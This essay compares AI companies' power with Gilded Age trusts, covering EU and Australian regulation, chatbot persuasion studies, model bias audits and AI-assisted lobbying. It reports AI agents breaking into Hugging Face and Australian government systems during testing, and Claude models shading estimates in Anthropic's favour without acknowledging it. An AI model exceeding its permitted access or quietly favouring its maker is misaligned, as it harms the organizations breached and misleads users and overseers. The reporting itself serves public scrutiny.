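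A company can also withhold a product. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The most successful case in a smaller market came before ChatGPT, in February 2021, when Facebook blocked news in Australia over a bill that would have made it pay publishers. The government amended the bill within days, and Facebook restored the news. In larger markets such threats have been less convincing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and withdrew the remark within days. When Italy's privacy regulator stopped ChatGPT that spring, OpenAI changed its privacy notices and age checks and restored the service in about a month.

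A company's home government may threaten other countries on its behalf. Canada planned to collect a 3 percent tax on large digital companies from June 30, 2025. Donald Trump broke off trade talks three days earlier, and Canada dropped the tax the night before it fell due. The tax covered digital services rather than AI, but the same companies would have paid much of it. Trump later threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American firms. The effect of such threats on European AI law is harder to tell, because European companies wanted changes too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

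Companies also argue that regulation will give China the lead in AI. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and warned that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on data that American companies could not. Chesterman finds that governments outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage, so the argument influences governments even where nobody has tested it. Standard Oil made a similar argument when it was competing with Russian oil. Rockefeller told a federal commission in 1899 that Americans needed large combinations to extend their business into foreign countries, but the Supreme Court later broke up the company.

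The argument is stronger for AI, which has military uses that kerosene mostly lacked. But it depends on China leaving its own companies alone, and since 2023 Chinese developers have had to register public chatbots with the government and control what the chatbots produce. The argument also applies to some rules more than others. A U.S. limit on training would bind only companies that train in the United States, while a European rule on sales also binds Chinese companies that sell in Europe.

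The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," and the two sides planned another exchange by November. The September announcements set up a way to exchange information and do not limit companies. If the talks ever produced limits that each side could verify, companies would lose much of the China argument.

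### What the European Union can do

Like the Sherman Act, the EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell in the territory it covers, wherever they are chartered or run their computers. Its copyright duties extend to training done abroad, which would have helped Getty. The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
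| August 2, 2025 | Makers of new general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can enforce these duties. |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. |
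| August 2, 2027 | Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply. |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, originally due in August 2026. |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027. |

The last two dates come from the Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 and 12 months, after complaints from industry and while Washington was pressing the EU over its digital rules. It left unchanged the date when the Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier companies. It also added the ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images. On the day that ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels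 Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that break the ban can be fined up to 7 percent of their worldwide turnover.

The Commission can inspect a general-purpose model, restrict its access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

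Three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days of sales. For a fast-growing company, it is fewer days of current sales, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic's reported growth implies revenue of about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Even if its last quarter doubled that total, the largest possible fine in 2026 would be about $150 million. At October's run rate, 3 percent would be $2.4 billion. The fine therefore lags behind the company's growth, as the law does. An order to withdraw a model doesn't have this lag, but it would also take the model away from European customers.

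The European Commission began by requesting information from AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. One set, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries. The other covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

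The European Commission's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into outside organizations during tests. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The office sent its requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. So the companies no longer decide alone what European officials may ask about, although Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". If an answer is inadequate, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

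Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it mainly governs models on the market and these models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who offered a compromise. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, a model that a company uses only internally could stay outside the Act until such an escape, and even then the company could contest the Act's application in court. The Supreme Court drew a similar line between manufacturing and trade in *E. C. Knight*.

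### A foreign parliament questions OpenAI

Australia had no law like the AI Act when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government portals. On June 19, 2026, while researching medical spending, the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 they emailed a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Much of this account comes from the Australian government's own emails, which a minister released at a senator's request. Parliament could get those emails from its own government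 regardless of what OpenAI chose to disclose.

A Senate inquiry then asked Altman and Amodei to appear on October 1. Both declined, and their companies said the invitation had come too late (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*). The Senate could not force them to appear because it cannot summon executives who are outside Australia, according to a Russian-language report, *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026).

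OpenAI did send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a separate joint committee of both houses on October 6. He apologized and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. The company had already changed its conduct somewhat. When another agent got into a New South Wales government system, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Publicity probably influenced OpenAI more than legal power did, because the company wanted to keep the goodwill of a government that was still deciding how to regulate it.

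On October 12 the joint committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to make early access to new models a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The access condition would affect only companies that want to train models there. But AI companies have also asked Australia to relax its copyright law, which gives Parliament a little bargaining power.

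On November 10 the Australian government announced a safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that officials had also suggested making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by one's own AI model. The joint committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes evaluators with "employee-like access". Companies that train models outside Australia could meet the requirement through a network of national AI safety institutes.

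None of this is law yet, but the Australian government plans to legislate in 2027. If it does, the statute will come six to eighteen months after the breach, a far shorter lag than any in the Gilded Age. It will be harder for the regulator to make an American company admit an evaluator to an office in San Francisco. If the company refused, Australia could fine it or bar it from selling to Australians, much as Texas did with Waters-Pierce.

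### Whether more regulators mean more checks

Whether having more regulators creates more checks depends on the kind of rule. If one government makes a company publish something, everyone can read it, so the strictest government sets the standard for the rest. Discoveries also spread across borders. OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

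The most lenient suitable country sets the effective limit on training, because a company can train there and sell elsewhere. New Jersey had the same effect on corporate charters. But few countries have enough chips and electricity for frontier training, so an AI company has fewer places to go than a trust, which needed only a lawyer and a filing fee to get a new charter. Rules on sales hold wherever the market is too valuable to leave, which probably includes the EU and may not include Australia.

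Having many regulators also makes them harder to subvert, since a company that wins over one legislature still has to deal with the others. That protection is weaker if a company's home government can press all of them at once, as it pressed Canada. It is weaker still where regulators have few powers. In Britain the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The select committee wants a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training. It also wants an international convention, presumably because a British pause would apply only in Britain.

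The United States is in a different position because the companies are based there. Standard Oil sold kerosene around the world and had a British subsidiary, the Anglo-American Oil Company, founded in 1888. American courts had no authority over oil sales in London, but the New Jersey holding company owned the subsidiary's shares, so the 1911 breakup separated it along with the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are also American companies, with their leaders and most of their staff in the United States. Congress can regulate them even if they sell in a hundred countries, and it could also override stricter state laws. Americans can therefore vote for the legislature that has authority over these companies, while Australians cannot.

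## Control over what the public knows

Americans can vote for the legislature that has authority over these companies, but this helps them only if they know what the companies are doing. In the Gilded Age, a corporate abuse usually became a public issue in four steps: someone found evidence, someone published it, enough people read it, and politicians responded. A company could try to interfere at any step.

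### How the news got past Gould and Standard Oil

In 1881 the financier Jay Gould took over the company that ran New York City's elevated trains, after he had used his newspaper to talk down its shares and a friendly judge had issued orders that helped him. *The New York Times* published an account of the affair that December. Theodore Roosevelt, a 23-year-old in his first term in the state assembly, read it and demanded an inquiry into the judge. The assembly agreed to investigate, but its committee cleared the judge.

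Gould had more ways to influence the news than almost anyone else of his time. He acquired the *New York World* in 1879 as part of a railroad deal. In February 1881 he took control of Western Union, which handled nearly 90 percent of the domestic telegraph business, according to Bunk's *Why We Need Government to Safeguard Against the New Robber Barons*. Western Union had long given low rates to the Associated Press, the cooperative through which newspapers shared reports, in return for its agreement not to support competing telegraph companies. Bunk writes that papers that called for telegraph reform suddenly stopped getting their dispatches on time, while more timid ones printed nothing against Gould's interests. Rival businessmen were certain that he read their telegrams.

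Some of this may be exaggerated, because people were ready to believe anything about Gould. But even in the worst account, he controlled only part of the press. His *World* lost money, and in 1883 he sold it to Joseph Pulitzer, who turned it against the monopolies and raised its circulation from about 15,000 to more than 100,000 in under a year and a half. James Gordon Bennett Jr., who published the *New York Herald*, and the silver magnate John Mackay laid rival cables across the Atlantic.

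National magazines later gave reformers another outlet. They had readers and advertisers all over the country, so no single railroad could cut off their income. *McClure's* ran Tarbell's history of Standard Oil from 1902 to 1904, and she drew much of it from court records and sworn testimony. In the 1890s, an advertising agency working for Standard Oil had paid Ohio newspapers to print favorable material as ordinary news, until the state's attorney general found the contracts. Ray Stannard Baker exposed the railroads' 1905 propaganda campaign against the rate bill in *McClure's* a few months before the Hepburn Act passed.

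Newspapers were also easy to check. Every reader of an edition got the same text, and a rival editor could buy a copy for a few cents and attack what was in it.

### When the company answers the questions

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Each person sees only their own answers, because a chatbot has no public edition as a newspaper does. A chatbot's owner can change the answers for everyone at once by retraining the model or editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question. The owner could also give different users different answers.

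The best-documented cases of an owner changing a chatbot's political behavior involve Grok, xAI's chatbot. In February 2025, within a week of a new model's release, users asked Grok for its system prompt and found that it contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee. On May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed within hours. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorization early that morning, and it started publishing its prompts. In July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within about two days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI withdrew the instruction.

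Outsiders caught these changes quickly because they were crude and because Grok answers many questions in public on X, Musk's social network. Subtler changes take longer to document. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September 2025 that updates through July had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. Nobody knows how many subtler changes have gone unnoticed, at xAI or elsewhere. If an assistant became slightly more favorable to one senator in private conversations, no single user could tell. Someone would have to compare thousands of answers from before and after the change. Published prompts help, but they do not show what a company changed in training.

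AI companies also affect whether newspapers can afford to investigate them. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. OpenAI pays several large publishers to license their articles. A newspaper that gets its readers through Google and some of its income from OpenAI is a little like one that got its news over Gould's wires. So far, though, this has not silenced the press. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers have followed.

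### How far a conversation can change minds

A slanted assistant matters politically only if it changes what people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 76,977 British adults. Each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

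The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Among models used as their developers released them, the most persuasive was a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 11.8 points. In one of the experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

The size of a model affected its persuasiveness less than how its developer finished training it. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, while Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.6 points from ten times as much computing power. Outsiders cannot observe this stage of training, which gives the big companies a private advantage. The advantage may not last, because the researchers made a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) about as persuasive as an earlier GPT-4o by training a second model to pick its best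 replies. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, so an owner who wanted to shift opinion would gain little from tailoring the argument to each user.

The models persuaded people mostly through the number of factual claims they made, and the claims became less accurate as they multiplied. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to argue with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A model told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

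*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or for sport. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions.

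| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 12.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus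 to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of these persuasive effects wore off. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 preprint, the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

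Even the immediate effects are hard to translate into politics. A point on an agreement scale does not equal a percentage point of the vote. Participants were paid to stay in the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the opinion experiments and included no rival persuader. In ordinary life, people can close the window or hear the other side the next day. But someone who asks the same assistant about the news every week for years gets far more exposure than these experiments provided, and repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect.

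Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the models, the companies supplying them could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. In the Gilded Age, only Western Union had a comparable position, because both sides of a dispute had to use its wires.

### Whether assistants favor their makers

An assistant may also be biased without anyone instructing it to be. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. The user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, and the researchers varied which one. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models were neutral, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

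A model might innocently take that question to be about the particular company, so the researchers also asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. In this version, the user shared a skeptical tweet that happened to tag one of the companies. The pattern was much the same, and Claude's written reasoning mostly did not mention any bias. In the investment question, Claude often noted a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the conflict had affected its estimate.

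Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, partly because they developed the tests mainly on Claude. Many of the biases were small, and the questions were about investments, jobs and the grading of other models' work. The tests do not settle whether Claude plays down a lawsuit or a safety incident at Anthropic, which would matter more to reformers.

Audits of this kind are still few, and their results conflict. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in word-association tests, models overwhelmingly linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference followed the new identity, which suggests that an owner could redirect the bias with a line of instructions. But *Structured but Fragile* (2026), which had models score cybersecurity plans under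 swapped labels, found an average difference of zero between the scores they gave plans carrying their own name and those they gave other plans.

Researchers have looked more often for partisan slant, and have mostly found that assistants lean left. In 2024, David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 models, and most scored left of center. In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood and colleagues at Stanford and Dartmouth, about 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models on 30 political topics. They rated nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the topics, and Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on the direction. This slant probably comes from the training text and the people who rate answers during training, since it does little for the companies' own interests.

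The slant also gave the government a reason to intervene. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", so a company that wants federal contracts now has a financial reason to adjust its model's politics. The company's owner could come to want the same adjustments as the government.

### What voters thought in November 2026

Americans' opposition to AI suggests that AI companies do not control public opinion. Two-thirds of voters in the November 2026 midterms said AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll reported by NDTV Profit (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The industry's political spending did not reverse this opposition, and *How AI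 Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into victories.

Data centers drew the strongest opposition. They were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Big majorities, including most self-described Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports that 40 of 41 local and state measures against data centers passed. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

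The same survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centers in August 2026, and 65 percent opposed them. In their own words, 28 percent of respondents raised environmental damage, 15 percent the quality of life nearby and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. People can see a data center from the road and the price of electricity on a bill, but an AI company's influence over an agency, or over an assistant's answers, is much harder to see. The exit polls provide little evidence of whether voters would notice it.

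The polls are good evidence that AI companies have not captured public opinion. They are weaker evidence that the companies could not do so, because nobody has shown that a major company tried to use its assistant to make people like AI. The Cato Institute piece argues that AI disinformation failed to disrupt the election because voters are quite discerning. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt this. In the 2026 preprint, whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Voters' limited exposure to the disinformation may better explain why it failed.

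### Tools for reporters

AI also makes some abuses easier to find. The 2025 persuasion study used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims, more than any newsroom could check by hand. The model's ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). In 2023 *The New York Times* trained software to find bomb craters in satellite images of Gaza, and reporters then checked the results. Tarbell spent years with the court files on Standard Oil, but a reporter with similar tools could search lobbying reports, contracts and lawsuits in every state within days.

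Betley and colleagues measured bias by asking a question many times, changing only the company's name, and having another model extract the answers. A newspaper could run such a test every week on every major assistant and publish the changes. Gould's rivals could see what his paper printed by buying a copy, and regular tests would restore some of that ability. Testers would need enough access to get the same answers as ordinary users, but a company could treat their accounts differently if it recognized them.

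A reporter who uses Claude to investigate Anthropic, or ChatGPT to investigate OpenAI, also depends on the company under investigation. Open-weight models reduce that problem because a newsroom can run one on its own computers, but they don't help reporters get evidence that never leaves the company. Software can search a million documents only after somebody releases them, as the Australian government did with its emails about OpenAI.

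### Whether an informed public is enough

Some people think public understanding could block most lawful routes to entrenchment. A company that wants a legislative majority, or a president elected to do its bidding, needs many votes. Voters who correctly understood their own interests would refuse, unless the company's power really was good for most of them. Control of information has also played a large part when democracies have decayed, so reformers have good reason to protect public understanding.

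This argument is strongest where a company needs a new law, such as a federal statute that would displace state AI laws. A bill has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, so an alert public has many chances to stop it. But as NDTV Profit notes, the same obstacles make it much easier for a determined opponent to stop or dilute regulation than for supporters to pass it. A company that is growing quickly under existing law may only need Congress to do nothing, so two-thirds of voters can be right about their interests and still not get a law.

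Companies can also gain political power without a vote. An agency can come to depend on a company's product through a series of ordinary contracts, and officials can make private deals against the public interest. By the time people find out, the arrangement may be too expensive to undo. People also need to know that others share their view before they will put much effort into acting on it, which is one reason published polls and independent newspapers matter even to citizens who have already made up their minds.

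The Gilded Age record supports a limited version of the argument. The Granger farmers knew they would benefit from lower railroad rates, but they waited decades for an effective federal remedy.

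## Lobbying, automated lobbying and campaign money

The farmers waited so long partly because the railroads influenced the judges and legislators who dealt with their complaints. A company has reason to buy such influence when it costs less than the penalty for breaking the law. Two economists used this comparison to explain why reformers after 1887 turned to regulators.

### The subversion cost

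Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, imagine a company that can prevent some accidents by paying for a precaution, such as better brakes. The government can fine the company, but the company can spend money to escape the fine, which they call subversion. Subversion includes bribery, but also delaying a trial, complaining to an official's superiors and giving money to an official's political opponents, much of which is legal. The subversion cost, X, is the least the company must spend to escape the fine, and it is higher when officials care more about enforcing the law or when enforcing it helps their careers more.

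If the fine is larger than X, the company pays X and skips the precaution. So a fine works only if it is smaller than X but large enough to make the precaution worth buying. Suppose the precaution costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 10 percent to 5 percent, and an inspector would notice its absence half the time.

| System | When the company pays | Smallest fine that works | In the example |
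|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | An inspector finds that it skipped the precaution | Cost ÷ chance of detection | $2 million |
| Lawsuits for negligence | An accident happens and it had skipped the precaution | Cost ÷ chance of an accident without the precaution | $10 million |
| Lawsuits under strict liability | An accident happens, whatever the company did | Cost ÷ reduction in the chance of an accident | $20 million |

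If escaping punishment would cost a company $5 million, a regulator can set a fine between $2 million and $5 million and the company will obey. Lawsuits fail because the company would rather spend $5 million on escaping than risk a penalty of $10 million or more. If the company then grows tenfold, the precaution costs $10 million and the regulator's fine has to be at least $20 million. Unless the cost of escaping has grown too, neither fines nor lawsuits will make the company obey. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a government in that position may do better with no rule at all, because companies would cause the same harm and also waste money on evasion.

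Glaeser and Shleifer think American companies grew too large for the courts to control. A government survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000, while by 1917 there were 278 companies with more than $20 million. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents got about eight months' pay on average, and about 40 percent got nothing. Regulators could check equipment and prices without waiting for an accident, so they could use smaller penalties, which companies had less reason to fight. Glaeser and Shleifer explain other reforms of the time similarly. Civil service reform and the recall of judges made officials and courts harder to influence, and trust-busting made the companies smaller.

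The history fits the model only loosely. Glaeser and Shleifer admit that companies had outgrown the courts years or even decades before the reforms came, and suggest that politicians acted once enough voters had suffered. The Interstate Commerce Commission still depended on the courts, which denied it power over rates. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects more broadly that companies can subvert regulators as well as judges, so neither is always the better choice. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that regulatory capture became a serious problem later in the twentieth century.

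The model suggests a problem with the EU's AI Act, whose fines grow with a company's turnover. A company that expected a fine of a few billion dollars could justify spending nearly as much on lawyers, delay and political pressure. Better detection avoids this problem because it allows smaller fines to deter violations. If the chance of detection rises from 10 to 50 percent, the smallest effective fine falls by four-fifths. This is a good argument for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as the Australian committee recommended.

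### What the companies report spending

Federal law now makes companies that employ lobbyists report their spending every quarter, so outsiders can see part of what they spend on influence. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, and all three amounts were company records. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

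The older companies have barely changed their spending. Meta spent $5.1 million and Google $3 million in the same quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), while Anthropic, which had just registered to lobby, spent at least $50,000. Anthropic's spending has therefore grown up to 42-fold in three years. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

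POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a nonprofit that investigates government, gives a higher total of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The individual figures add up to $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae attributes to different accounting methods. POGO also cites a count by the American Action Forum, another nonprofit, of at least 99 bills about AI in the current Congress. Anthropic lobbied on child safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centers. OpenAI lobbied on subjects including copyright, security tests and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

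These are tiny sums for such large companies. Anthropic took in enough revenue to cover its third-quarter lobbying budget in about 16 minutes. OpenAI needed about 20, based on the $10 billion in quarterly revenue that CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* reports. The accounting method that both companies use leaves out state lobbying, advertising and election spending, so the totals don't measure the full cost of influence. Still, both companies could multiply their lobbying many times over at little expense relative to their revenue.

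### Tracking bills, drafting text and finding the right official

In the model, anything that lets a company put more pressure on officials for the same money lowers X. AI could do this by taking over some of a lobbyist's work, which includes following bills, drafting text, finding officials who might change their minds, producing signs of public support and helping friendly candidates win.

Researchers began testing language models as lobbyists around the time ChatGPT came out. In January 2023 John Nay, then at Stanford, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether particular bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right about 75 percent of the time, slightly above the 71 percent it would have scored by always answering "irrelevant". Nay also had it draft letters to the sponsors of the relevant bills. In an experiment published the same year, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell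 sent state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by students and others by the older GPT-3. Legislators answered both kinds about equally often on three of six issues, and answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on the other three.

These results are now out of date. By early 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take an expert far longer than checking whether a bill affects a company's business. A lawyer can also easily review the result of such a check. Current models can probably follow every bill in all 50 states for a small fraction of what a team of analysts would cost. But software companies already sold bill tracking before ChatGPT, so large companies gain less from this than groups that could never afford it.

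AI has also made legislation easier to draft. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. But companies and advocacy groups have long written finished drafts for legislators, who still had to agree to introduce them. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today* and its partners found more than 10,000 state bills copied largely from model legislation over eight years, of which more than 2,100 became law.

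There is much less evidence that AI can find persuadable officials. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier warned in *The New York Times* in January 2023 that it could identify the legislators with the most leverage over a bill and suggest how to approach them. A model can sort public records of votes, speeches and donations, but much of what an experienced lobbyist knows comes from private conversations. The experiments on British voters also give reason for doubt, since giving the models information about the listener barely made them more persuasive. Senators may differ from voters in this respect, and they have staff who argue back.

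### Emails to an air regulator

The clearest recent dispute over manufactured public support comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which Canary Media says regulates the air for more than 17 million people, considered rules that would put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and expected them to prevent almost 2,500 early deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on a proposal, but this time it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

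The headline of GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted *Los Angeles Times* investigation, overstates the article's evidence. Reporters could not establish how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick denies using AI to fabricate messages or sending any without consent. When the air district asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written, only five replied, and three of those said they knew nothing about the emails. Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the campaign, did not answer questions about who paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility.

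Agency insiders said the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had switched sides, so a small influence could have been enough. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, a court had struck down a similar ban in Berkeley, and many residents came to the meeting worried about costs. There is good reason to suspect that some people did not write the emails sent in their names. It is much less certain that the emails decided the vote, and nobody has shown that a machine wrote them.

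Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that wants stricter air rules, reports that a coalition whose backers include oil companies used another AI-powered platform to email regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area. The group says some of the supposed senders had never agreed to it. Planning Magazine describes emails supporting a gas pipeline that made county commissioners in North Carolina suspicious.

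Fake comments are older than these tools. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on the proposed repeal of Wheeler's Open Internet Rule, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of them. A 19-year-old student had used simple software to submit more than 7 million against repeal. The commissioners voted along party lines, as they probably would have done without any comments.

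### Who gains when lobbying gets cheaper

Opponents can use the same tools as the companies. Planning Magazine mentions an AI service in Britain that helps residents object to housing projects. Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators* shows that supporters of the Southern California rules also ran a comment drive, though it produced far fewer comments. Software that reads every bill and drafts a competent response may be worth more to a small group than to Meta, which can already pay people to do both.

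Officials can also learn to ignore mass automated comments. Agencies have to consider the arguments in comments, but they do not have to count them as votes. Some are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Officials who stop trusting emails will also discount the real ones. A company loses little when this happens, because it can still send a lobbyist the official knows, hire a former aide or pay for a campaign, while a resident with asthma may have had no way to reach the official except email.

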